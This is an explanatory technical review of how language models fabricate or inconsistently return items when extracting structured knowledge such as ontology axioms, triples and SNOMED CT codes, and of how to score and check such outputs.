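# Hallucination and run-to-run inconsistency in formal knowledge extracted by language models, and how to test for them

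## Extracting formal knowledge, and the ways an output can fail

Formal knowledge is knowledge in a form that software can process without interpreting prose, such as a filled-in record, a medical code, a statement in a graph or a rule in a logic. Extraction means getting it out of documents or other sources. Older extraction programs needed large sets of hand-labelled examples for every new kind of document, while a large language model needs few or none. The user gives the model a text, a list of terms or just a topic, and asks for structured output, which is output in a fixed format such as JSON (a common text format for data), triples or axioms.

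A language model extracting formal knowledge may invent some of the items it returns, and the same request can return different items on different runs. Measuring either problem requires first defining what an item is and what makes one wrong. What makes an item wrong depends on the kind of extraction.

### Triples, ontologies and axioms

The smallest common unit of formal knowledge is the triple, a statement made of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues, 2026), the line "EBIT margin was 3.4 (4.9)%" in a company report yields the triple (EBIT_margin, has_value, 3.4%). Triples that share subjects and objects link into a knowledge graph.

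An ontology is a formal list of the classes and properties of a domain, with the rules, called axioms, that hold among them. A class is a kind of thing, such as Person, and individual people are its instances. A property is a relation that triples may use, such as enrolledAt. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five common types of axiom, which the table below illustrates with a small university vocabulary. "Student under Person" means "Student is a subclass of Person".

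| Axiom type | Logic form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | C₁ ⊑ C₂ | Student under Person: every student is a person |
| Disjoint | C₁ ⊑ ¬C₂ | Person disjoint from Document: nothing is both |
| Subproperty | P₁ ⊑ P₂ | enrolledAt under affiliatedWith: whoever enrols at a university has an affiliation with it |
| Domain | ∃P.⊤ ⊑ C | The domain of enrolledAt is Student: whoever enrols somewhere is a student |
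| Range | ⊤ ⊑ ∀P.C | The range of enrolledAt is Organisation: whatever people enrol at is an organisation |

The middle column uses description logic, the family of logics behind ontology languages. The sign ⊑ means that everything in the class on its left is also in the class on its right, ¬ means "not", and ⊤ is the class of all things. ∃P.⊤ is the class of things that have at least one value for the property P, and a domain axiom puts all of these things in C. ∀P.C is the class of things whose P-values, if they have any, all belong to C, and a range axiom puts everything in this class. Domain and range axioms are easy to mix up. Bakker and colleagues' overview of the axioms defines both correctly in words but swaps their logical forms.

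Software for the standard Web Ontology Language (OWL) uses domain and range axioms to infer types, not to reject triples. If the domain of birthDate is Person and a triple gives Dublin a birth date, the software concludes that Dublin is a person. A contradiction appears only if the ontology also makes Person disjoint from City and the data lists Dublin as a city. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) therefore separates contradictions, which hold on any reading of the axioms, from mismatches, which exist only if the axioms are treated as constraints on the data as it stands. Many errors cause neither. In one of the paper's invented examples, a faulty query answers "Who founded Dublin?" with the people born there. The answer is wrong, but it passes every type check because people are the right type of thing to be born in a place.

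### What the model works from, and what "correct" then means

When a model works from a supplied text, an item is correct if the text supports it. Wesslund and colleagues gave models the annual reports of two companies, five sentences at a time, along with an ontology that defined the permitted relations. They had no answer key (a reference set of correct items), so they checked whether each triple's subject and object appeared in the passage and whether its relation appeared in the ontology. They illustrate the failures with a passage that begins "Net cash was SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn" and then names investing activities as the main driver. A triple with the subject "The Group" fails because that subject is not in the passage, and one with the amount SEK 27.2 bn fails because the number is wrong. A triple with the relation driven_by also fails, even though the passage supports it, because the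 ontology has no such relation.

These failures differ greatly in seriousness. "The Group" is presumably the company whose report it is, and only the altered amount would put a false statement in a database. The checks also miss some errors. The triple (Net cash, has_value, SEK 27.5 bn) passes all of them, yet 27.5 is the figure in brackets, which in such reports is usually the previous year's. *TRIAGE* (2026) separates the questions more clearly: whether the source text supports a triple, whether the triple fits the ontology's vocabulary and types, and whether it avoids contradicting other triples or axioms. None of these tests whether the source is true, so if an annual report misstates a figure, the correct extraction contains the misstated figure.

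A term list gives the model less information than a text does. In OntoAxiom, a benchmark by Bakker and colleagues, the prompt lists the class and property names of a published ontology but includes no source text, and the model has to propose the axioms. It must rely on its own knowledge of how the classes and properties relate. An axiom counts as correct if the published ontology contains it.

Other tasks start from questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. One question in the benchmark from *CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is "Which plants eat animals?", and the answer key includes the class CarnivorousPlant, which does not appear in the question. A class that is absent from the input can therefore be a mistake in one task and a requirement in another, so anyone judging an extraction has to know which instruction the model received.

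When a model extracts knowledge from its own memory, there is no source to compare the output with, so a triple is correct if it is true of the world. The largest published example is *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Hu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for triples about every named entity in the answers, and so on for ten layers. This produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. Nobody can check that many, so they automatically checked 1,000 random triples against web searches and found 75.5% true and 19.5% false. The remaining 5% were plausible but undecided, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

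That sample shows what share of the output is right, but measuring what share of the truth the output contains is harder because no complete list of truths exists. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) used a substitute. For each of 10,000 entities, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and extracted about 110 reference triples from them. They scored 20 models on a sample of 500 entities, and no model's output covered more than 35% of the reference triples. The collected documents supported 92.8% of the triples from GPT-5 Nano, the most cautious model, but its output covered only 8.9% of the reference. The documents are also incomplete, so a true but obscure triple that they do not mention counts against the model. In a check on 100 entities, a 20-document collection held only 41% of the information in a 200-document one.

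Giordano and Razniewski also asked three older models about 100 entities that do not exist, including the "Valdora Strait" and an underground railway in Dresden. The correct answer for each was an empty list. GPT-5.4 returned 213 triples about 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 returned 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout returned 617 about 91.

### Scoring one small output

Take an extraction from a term list. The prompt gives five classes, Agent, Person, Student, Organisation and Document, and asks for the axioms that hold among them. The answer key has four:

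- Person under Agent
- Student under Person
- Organisation under Agent
- Person disjoint from Document

The model also returns four axioms:

| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Person under Agent | right, and in the key |
| Student under Agent | follows from the key, but is not in it |
| Document under Organisation | wrong |
| Author under Person | uses a class that the prompt did not give |

Precision is the share of output items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the model output. *OAEI-LLM-T* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) defines precision as |A ∩ R| / |A| and recall as |A ∩ R| / |R|, where A is the output and R is the key. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. Here A and R each contain four items and share one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.25.

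This strict scoring counts Student under Agent as an error, although the key implies it, since every student is a person and every person is an agent. Bakker and colleagues also scored strictly, but they acknowledge that a more lenient rule could accept Pizza under Thing when the key places Pizza under Food and Food under Thing. If implied axioms are accepted, precision in the example rises to 0.5. Recall stays at 0.25 because the output implies no further items in the key, and F1 becomes 0.33.

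Li and colleagues go further with their hierarchy closure measure, which runs a reasoner (a program that derives what axioms imply) on both the key and the output and compares all the resulting subclass relations. In the example, the key yields four relations (its three subclass axioms plus Student under Agent). The output yields five, because Author under Person and Person under Agent imply Author under Agent. The two sets share two relations, so precision is 0.4, recall 0.5 and F1 0.44. The comparison ignores the disjointness axiom, and the invented class counts as two errors instead of one. The same four lines of output have now scored 0.25, 0.33 and 0.44, so readers should check papers' matching rules before comparing their F1 scores.

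These numbers do not distinguish between kinds of failure, and the three imperfect items in the output have little in common. The item that places Author under Person is a fabrication, which is an output item that names something that does not exist or that its source does not contain. The statement is sensible, but the task was to relate five given classes, and Author is not one of them. A program can detect the fabrication by looking up the name in the list of classes.

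Placing Document under Organisation is an ordinary error, because both classes are real but the relation between them is false. Neither lookup nor a reasoner would catch it, since the key makes Document disjoint from Person but has nothing that contradicts placing it under Organisation. If the model had put Document under Person instead, the reasoner would have found that no document could exist.

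The answer that Student falls under Agent shows a gap in the key, but the gap is harmless and a reasoner can close it. Other gaps need a human, because the people who write keys leave out true statements or include doubtful ones. Qiang and colleagues, who study the matching of classes between two ontologies, found that "so-called 'gold standard' references can be faulty", and keep a separate category for disputed items that have some basis in fact. They also mark answers that are too general or too specific. Whether an overly general answer is wrong depends on the task. ConferenceRole is wrong if the question is which class is equivalent to Chair, but Agent is a true answer to what Student falls under, though less informative than Person.

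The output also lacks three items in the key. Qiang and colleagues count such omissions as hallucinations, along with every other mismatch between output and key. Usage varies elsewhere too. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, the definition they favour. For formal output, a narrow sense is more useful because it picks out the failures that a lookup or a comparison with the source can catch. From here on, "hallucination" means fabrication and does not include omissions.

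### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

All of this concerns a single output. Outputs can also differ when the model, prompt and input are all unchanged, which is called run-to-run variation. Suppose someone sends the request about the five classes ten times and counts how often each axiom appears. The counts here are made up for illustration.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Person under Agent, 10 of 10 runs | Student under Person, 4 of 10 runs |
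| Incorrect | Document under Organisation, 10 of 10 runs | Author under Person, 3 of 10 runs |

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, classify answers to multiple-choice questions by correctness and consistency in this way, though they vary the prompt and not just the run, and call the resulting disagreement prompt multiplicity. They merge the two unstable cells into one category, randomness. They argue that a correct answer that depends on the wording of the prompt deserves as much caution as an incorrect one, since another wording might have produced a false answer. The same argument applies to repeated runs. When results vary between runs, someone who runs the extraction once and gets Student under Person has the right answer by luck.

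Over repeated runs, low counts identify the unstable items, but counts such as 4 of 10 and 3 of 10 don't show which of those items are correct. Counts also can't distinguish a stable correct item, such as Person under Agent, from a stable error, which is a wrong item that the model returns on every or nearly every run, such as Document under Organisation. If the user keeps only the items that appear in more than half of the runs, the filter removes the fabrication but also removes a correct axiom, and it keeps the stable error, which appears in every run.

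There is evidence that this is a practical problem in question answering, where each request has one answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 random samples for each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They then tested a detector that treats disagreement among samples as a sign of error. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

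The models in that study date from 2024, but a newer study supports the same conclusion. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with and without their reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This makes agreement between runs weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

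The threshold for calling an item "stable" across runs is a convention. Tan and colleagues require unanimity. Ganesh and colleagues require two randomly chosen prompts to give the same answer with a probability of at least 0.8. If we apply that second threshold to whether an item appears in a run, an item that appears in nine of ten runs passes (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), but one that appears in eight fails (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

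A second convention sets when two items count as the same. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, extracted triples from the memory of GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics, with identical settings and the temperature, which controls randomness, at zero. The outputs were similar in size, but two runs on the same topic shared on average only 33% to 51% of the named entities that appeared in either. Some of this difference arises because exact matching treats variants of a name, such as "Marduk Temple" in one run and "Temple of Marduk" in the next, as two unstable entities, when a reader would recognize one stable entity.

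The word "confabulation" has nearly opposite meanings in the literature. Ganesh and colleagues note that some authors reserve it for random inventions, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist through every rephrasing. The terms "stable error" and "unstable error" avoid the confusion.

Omissions can be stable too. If all ten runs leave out Organisation under Agent, counting what appears across the runs won't reveal the omission. Finding it requires an answer key or a reader who knows the domain.

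## Checking for invented entities, codes and values

Software finds fabrications more easily than any other error because each one names something that is missing from a list or a text. The table lists the usual checks in order of effort. Running the easiest checks first leaves fewer items for the rest to examine.

| Check | What it needs | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse and fit the schema? | The schema | Any value of the right type |
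| Is every name in the allowed vocabulary? | The list of permitted names | False statements that use permitted names |
| Does every identifier exist in the right release? | The release files | A real code for the wrong thing |
| Is the value in the source? | The source text | A real value in the wrong role |
| Does the item contradict the ontology? | An ontology that fits the data, and software to apply it | False statements whose types are right |

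### Structure and vocabulary

A schema lists the keys a record must contain and the type of value each key takes. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested extraction from 995 office messages, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment. In one message, an employee reports a fault with shared drives that first appeared on 05.10.2023. The schema requires the date to have two digits, two digits and four digits, separated by full stops, so it accepts 10.05.2023 and 99.99.9999 as well as the correct date.

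GPT-4o wrote the messages from prepared records, and those records served as the answer key. Tenckhoff and colleagues removed or corrected message-record pairs that did not match. They compared five ways of asking 22 open models for JSON. In JSON mode, the software that runs the model restricts its output to valid JSON of any shape, while schema enforcement also requires the JSON to fit the schema. The table gives totals over all the models. A single record can contain several wrong or missing values.

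| Request | Perfect records | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing keys or values | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode only | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| JSON mode, with schema and example in the prompt | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema enforcement only | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema enforcement, with schema and example in the prompt | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

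Enforcing the schema as well as including it in the prompt almost eliminated unusable outputs, but wrong values and extra keys rose by nearly half. These totals overstate the harm, because an output that enforcement makes usable can add several wrong values to the count, whereas an unusable one adds none. Still, some models got worse even though they had few or no unusable outputs to fix. DeepSeek-R1 14B produced only one unusable output without enforcement, but its perfect records fell from 433 to 364 with it. GPT-4o, which Tenckhoff and colleagues ran for comparison, also got worse, and its flawed records rose from 473 to 555.

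One possible reason for the increase in wrong values is that an enforced schema stops the model from omitting a required field, so it has to put something there. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, records with a missing value fell from about 43 to 3, but records with a wrong value rose by about 90, so forced guesses can't explain the whole increase. Any text that differs from the reference answer also counts as wrong, even a harmless rewording of the fault description. The figures show that a valid structure is no evidence of correct content, but they don't measure how much the models invented. Anyone who enforces a schema should at least allow fields to be null when the source has no answer.

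The vocabulary check compares each name in the output with the list of permitted names, and so catches Author in the earlier example. It also flags harmless variants, such as "Organization" with a z, unless the program standardizes spelling and capitals first. If a schema includes the list and is enforced, the model cannot return names outside it. However, a model that would have returned Author may then return a permitted class in a false axiom, which no lookup can detect. It helps to run a sample without the restriction first, to see how often the model goes outside the list.

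Judging a name by how convincing it looks is a poor substitute for looking it up. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that involved plausible but nonexistent entities. The largest models supported their inventions with version numbers, quotations from vendor manuals and troubleshooting tables. Even the model with the lowest hallucination rate invented standard-library methods in a task that had a real solution. The three best models gave some warning that something was wrong in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest. Such warnings are useful in prose, but they can't be included in a JSON field that holds only a class name.

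### Identifiers and the SNOMED CT study

Many vocabularies give each entry an identifier, and a language model can write an identifier that looks right but matches no entry. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical concepts, is good for measuring this because a code, such as 233604007 for pneumonia, is either in a given release or not. Wikidata identifiers and legal citations can be checked the same way.

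Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, used 272 hospital discharge summaries, 204 for training and 68 for testing. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to link clinical terms in the notes to SNOMED CT codes. None of the three had any training on the notes, so their scores appear to rest on the 68 test notes. Each model worked in four settings:

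- **End-to-end:** the model finds the terms, gives the position of each in the text by counting characters, and writes the codes.
- **Mention:** the model quotes each term, with a number for which occurrence it means, and writes the code. A program works out the position.
- **Supplied spans:** the model receives the correct terms with their positions and writes only the codes.
- **Retrieval:** the model quotes the terms, a program finds five candidate codes for each, and the model chooses one.

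A code counted as invented if it did not exist in the US release of 1 March 2025, which was current at the time. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of all code occurrences that were invented, and the second is the share of distinct codes that were.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
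| Mention | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Supplied spans | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The two figures differ because real codes recur more often than invented ones. Suppose a model writes one real code 90 times and ten invented codes once each. The invented share is 10% of occurrences but 91% of distinct codes (10 of 11). The share of occurrences is usually more relevant to a hospital because it measures what fraction of the entries in its records contain invented codes. Many real codes also appeared only once or twice, so rarity alone does not identify the invented ones.

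Born and colleagues conclude that supplying the correct spans makes models invent more. All three models did invent more than in the mention setting, but only GPT-5.2 invented more on both measures than in the end-to-end setting. Compared with the end-to-end setting, Opus had lower rates on both measures, though its rate per occurrence barely changed, while Sonnet's rate rose on one measure and fell on the other.

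The prompts may explain why the mention setting did better. A model that chooses its own terms can skip one whose code it does not know. The prompt for supplied spans required exactly one numeric code for every term, with no way to decline, while the end-to-end prompt allowed 000000000 for "not found". Nobody tested this explanation by changing only that instruction, but that would be easy to do.

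Most of the terms with the most invented codes were short abbreviations, many of them for blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. In each setting without retrieval, at least half of the 100 worst terms had a real code in the answer key. There was no detectable difference between common and rare terms, so a user can't limit the lookup to rare ones.

The Claude models tended to fail by writing numbers that resembled SNOMED CT codes, while GPT-5.2 more often switched to another vocabulary, such as LOINC, which covers laboratory tests and other measurements. For MCV (mean corpuscular volume), GPT-5.2 sometimes gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code for that test, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumour. A lookup in SNOMED CT rejects both, although a program that recognized the LOINC format could have recovered the first.

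#### What the check digit catches

The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which a fixed formula computes from the other digits. If the other digits are 23360400, the last must be 7. A program can test the check digit without a copy of the vocabulary, and the test catches every change to a single digit.

The test would have caught nearly all the inventions in this study. Born and colleagues report that, without retrieval, between 18.7% and 54.5% of distinct codes were malformed, meaning that they broke the rules for writing a code. Almost all of these had a wrong check digit. Set against the invention rates above, malformed codes made up 96% to 99% of the distinct inventions. (The paper's conclusion puts the share at "roughly one-third", which its own tables contradict.)

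A lookup is still necessary because some invented codes can pass the check-digit test. A random last digit is correct one time in ten, so about 10% of completely random codes would pass. The observed share was lower, possibly because many invented codes were near copies of real ones, or because some made-up codes matched real ones by chance and so did not count as inventions. Future models may also get better at producing valid check digits without getting better at recalling real codes.

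#### The right release

The result of an existence check depends on which release it uses and which columns it reads. Without retrieval, 3.6% to 4.7% of distinct codes were real but inactive, meaning SNOMED CT had withdrawn them. Inactive codes stay in the release files with a marker, so a lookup must read the marker as well as check that the code is listed, or it will accept withdrawn codes. The figures imply that the invention rates exclude most inactive codes, because for GPT-5.2 in the end-to-end setting, malformed codes (18.7%) and inactive codes (4.6%) add up to more than the total for invented codes (19.5%).

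Organizations can also add their own codes to SNOMED CT through extensions, and all three models mixed codes from several extensions. When given the spans, Opus used codes from the extensions of Britain's National Health Service and of Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. These codes are real, but a hospital that uses neither extension may be unable to interpret them.

A system that chooses codes from a fixed list can still return codes from the wrong version. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial service, never invented a code in these tests, but 3.5% of the codes it returned were inactive, and its codes came from 14 extensions.

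#### Real codes that are wrong

When the models were given the spans, 30% of GPT-5.2's codes matched the answer key, compared with 39% of Sonnet's and 45% of Opus's. Removing every invented code raises these figures only to 35%, 48% and 52%. According to this key, 48% to 65% of the codes that pass a lookup are therefore wrong.

The answer key is open to question because the study comes from Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and Born and colleagues used the company's software to re-annotate the notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the software's links as unsuitable. In one note, the original key linked "Na" to the code for a blood sodium measurement, but the new key uses the code for a serum sodium measurement, so a model that returns the original code is now marked wrong. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the re-annotation favours their own system. This bias does not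 affect the check for whether a code exists, which relies on the official release, but in the supplied-spans setting the company's software also chose many of the terms that the models had to code.

Retrieval nearly eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 invented none and each Claude model invented one, which a program could have blocked by rejecting any code outside the five candidates. But F1 was only 19% to 23%. KIRI, an open-source system that looks terms up in a dictionary, reached 78%, though it was trained on the other 204 notes. With retrieval, the model can't choose the right code if the search leaves it out of the five candidates. It is unclear whether retrieval made the codes better or worse overall, because F1 was higher in the mention setting, at 44% to 61%, but the overlap with the key, measured in characters of text, was higher with retrieval.

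Retrieval has also given uneven results for ICD-10, the disease classification behind many billing codes. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), small open models returned fabricated codes, partial codes and index numbers in the diagnosis field. Supplying reference entries helped the models find several codes they had missed, but some models still invented diagnoses.

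### Newer models and guessing

The three models in the SNOMED CT study are no longer the newest, and comparable rates for their successors are hard to find. Orzechowski and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in their study of ontologies as checkers. They planned to report how often each model invented an identifier but did not compute the figure.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, provides newer evidence on the related question of how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

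A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, with 68% of questions right, and a net score of 46 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It therefore got about 22% wrong and gave partial answers or refusals to about 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 32% that it answered wrongly, works out at roughly 70%. For extraction, a slightly less accurate model that leaves fields empty may be the better choice.

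In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are not directly comparable with later ones, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the easiest questions and those already public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. It also asks each of the 3,000 questions only once, so the results do not show how much a rate would vary between runs.

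These questions test memory, so the rates apply more to codes a model writes from memory than to values it copies from a document. Users can measure guessing on their own task by including some inputs whose correct output is empty, as Giordano and Razniewski did with entities that don't exist.

### Values and the source

When the model works from a text, a program can search the text for each value. This catches altered amounts but misses a real figure taken from the wrong year, as in the earlier financial example. The search also raises false alarms when the output format changes a correct value. If a message has "5 October 2023" and the schema requires 05.10.2023, the program must convert both to the same form before comparing them. Codes never appear in a clinical note, so the program must instead search for the term that the model coded.

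Some pipelines make the model return a verbatim quotation with every item, so that the program can search the text for the exact words. Asking the model for positions in the text works much less well. In the SNOMED CT study, Born and colleagues compared the characters assigned to each concept in the output and in the key, using Jaccard similarity (the number of characters in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap was 0.15% when GPT-5.2 had to count characters itself, and 5.4% when it quoted the term and a program found the position.

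Models can also alter text they are told to copy verbatim. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* describes a test in which models had to copy a doctor's note unchanged into a JSON field. A DeepSeek model and the smallest Gemma 3 model often summarized or edited the note, while Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-4 copied it consistently. The program should therefore compare values with the original file, never with the model's copy.

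Errors also arise when the source is already structured and the model only has to present it. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* studied a working travel assistant that receives lists of flights from booking services and rewrites them for the user. The experiment fixed the flight data in advance and gave the model only the list and an instruction to present it, with 50 queries in each of four conditions. In three conditions the model wrote the answer itself, as formatted text, as a block of JSON or under an enforced schema, and in each it altered 11% to 13% of the values. The alterations ranged from wrong times, which would mislead a traveller, to abbreviated names, which would not.

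In the fourth condition, the program sent the flight data directly to the user's screen alongside the model's text. This guaranteed perfect fidelity and was 3.8 times faster than having the model write formatted text. The three formats written by the model had similar averages but differed on the longest lists, where the failures included rows that disappeared without any error message. Searching the source for each output value does not reveal a missing row, so a program should also compare the number of rows. When a value needs no interpretation, it is safer for the program to copy it than for the model to retype it.

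### Contradictions with the ontology

An ontology can expose false statements whose names and values are all real, such as a birth date for a city. But the ontology can also be wrong or fit the data badly, and then a check against it rejects correct items. Orzechowski and colleagues measured both effects on agents that answer questions by querying UniProt, a database of proteins. They checked queries and their results rather than extracted triples, but checking against axioms works the same way in both cases.

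Seven models answered 210 questions three times each, and 3,383 of the answers contained a query the software could check. Orzechowski and colleagues compared the ontology that UniProt's publishers maintain with one derived from the data, which records the classes each property actually connects. They also had Claude Opus 5.5 write ontologies from a summary of the data with the names hidden.

| Ontology | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
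|---|---|---|
| Published by UniProt | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.0% | 1.8% |

The published ontology caught the most wrong answers, but it flagged correct answers at almost the same rate. Of the answers it flagged, 17.1% were wrong, compared with 15.5% of all answers, so it did hardly better than flagging at random. The other two ontologies were more reliable when they flagged an answer, but they missed more than nine in ten errors.

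Two people examined a sample of the false alarms from the published ontologies. They agreed that 17 came from terms that the data used but the ontology did not declare, and that 11 came from treating axioms as constraints when the data was merely incomplete. UniProt's ontology also contradicts its own data in places. For example, it declares that one property's values are floating-point numbers, but all 139 values in the data are integers. On a private graph, most triples used different identifiers from those in the ontology. There, the checks flagged more than half of the correct answers from each of the six models that gave enough correct answers to measure.

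To find out which kinds of error the checks could catch, Orzechowski and colleagues also planted faults in correct queries. The published ontology caught 77% of the faults that replaced an identifier with an invented one. Looking up each identifier in the graph would have caught them all, since the invented ones were not in it. Neither the published ontology nor the one derived from the data caught any of the 245 faults that changed a query's meaning but kept its form, such as asking for a maximum instead of a minimum. The models' own errors were mostly of this kind. In the sample that the two people examined, most of the missed errors came from following the wrong relation through the graph or applying the wrong filter.

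A language model can also judge each answer. On the models' real answers, this flagged 40% of the wrong ones and 16% of the correct ones, a better result than any of the three ontologies in the table. But when the agent retried after a flag, it corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. With flags from the published ontology, it corrected 28 and made 5 wrong. It is therefore safer to use a judge's flags to prompt human review than to trigger automatic changes.

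Anyone who plans to filter an extraction with an ontology can first measure the filter's false alarms by running it on items that people have already confirmed. If those items are correct, every flag points to a problem in the ontology or in how the software applies it.

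## Checking the answer key for errors

Automatic scoring counts every output item that has no match in the answer key as an error, but many of these items turn out to be right when someone checks them. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a study of systems that extract the unstated limitations of scientific papers, sorted 100 of these apparent false positives by hand. Of these, 13 were factually wrong, 40 were correct but more specific than the key, and 27 were plausible but missing from the key. The other 20 broke the task's rules by repeating limitations that the source papers had already stated.

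### Why a correct item can be missing from the key

The key is often incomplete. The benchmark by Bakker and colleagues uses published ontologies as keys. Its ontology for smart appliances has 31 classes and no disjointness axioms, so every disjointness that a model proposes there counts as wrong, however obvious it is. Its ontology for the Nord Stream pipeline attack has 35 properties but only one domain axiom and one range axiom. Bakker and colleagues also cite an older study in which experts judged 48.2% of automatically proposed axioms to be useful additions to an ontology.

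A key can also imply an item without listing it, like Student under Agent in the earlier example. Using a reasoner to credit such items is fair but may change scores little. When Li and colleagues did so, the average share of required axioms that models recovered rose only from 20.2% to 21.6%, because the models wrote few chains of subclasses from which the reasoner could draw inferences.

Synonyms matter more, as when a model writes containsComponent where the key has hasPart. With exact matching, Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 51.7% for classes and 30.0% for properties. Matching by similarity of meaning gave 73.9% and 63.3%, but some of that gain is spurious because this method also pairs short names that mean different things. Combining several similarity measures gave 67.1% and 55.2%.

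Some mismatches come from omissions in the key, and others from its conventions. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, studied triples extracted from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages with a human-made key. Two language models judged samples of the apparent errors and found that the text supported 20.5% of those from Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1, although the key lacked them. About another fifth broke one of the key's conventions, for example by using a general location relation where the key names the administrative area. Some of these are real errors, so Lin and colleagues did not count them as omissions.

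Accepting the omissions alone would raise precision from 0.421 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.307 to 0.42 for GPT-4.1, but no person checked these judgements. A published revision of the key raises precision only to 0.426 and 0.311. However, its additions all concern pairs of entities the key already related, so it could not confirm triples about other pairs.

Answer keys also contain wrong answers. When Qwen and the key linked a name to different knowledge-base entries, the judges said the key was wrong in 65% of the sampled cases.

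Qiang and colleagues categorize such disagreements in ontology matching. The table shows the categories for the class Chair, whose correct match is Chairman.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing from the output | The key has Chairman, and the model gives no match |
| Missing from the key | The model gives Chairman, and the key has no match |
| False | ConferenceFurniture |
| Disputed | ConferenceChair |
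| Too broad | ConferenceRole |
| Too narrow | SessionChair |

When ten models matched human anatomy to mouse anatomy, GPT-4o classified very few of the incorrect matches as false and most as disputed or too narrow. However, its instructions defined a false match as "irrelevant" to the expected class and a disputed match as "relevant", so a related but plainly wrong class could be labeled disputed. GPT-4o also did not classify the matches missing from the answer key, where omissions are most likely to be found.

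### The healthcare software graph

Hospitals choosing software want to know which other hospitals use a product and which systems it connects to. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, built a knowledge graph of these customers and integrations with Elion, an online marketplace for healthcare software. A relation enters the graph only with a verbatim quote from a saved web page. The quote lets anyone check the relation but does not prove it, so most of the pipeline decides whether the page really supports the claim:

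1. **Collection.** A program crawls the vendor's website, and a language-model agent searches the rest of the web.
2. **Extraction.** A model reads each page and proposes relations with quotes, including doubtful ones.
3. **Quote repair.** About one quote in eleven joins separate pieces of the page. If at least 75% of its characters match, a program replaces it with the page's own text from the first piece to the last.
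4. **Whole-page reading.** If the quote fails to name both sides of the relation, or needed repair, a model reads the whole page without seeing the quote. It gives an argument, a verdict and a proof sentence, which a program then looks for on the page.
5. **Fixed checks.** Fourteen rules reject structural faults, such as "hospitals" in place of a named hospital.
6. **Panel.** Five identical model calls each answer nine yes/no questions, such as whether the relation is a completed fact and not a plan. They see at most 6,000 characters of the page, plus any finding from the whole-page reading. Five of the questions count for customers and seven for integrations, and a relation fails if fewer than half of the calls say yes to any that counts.

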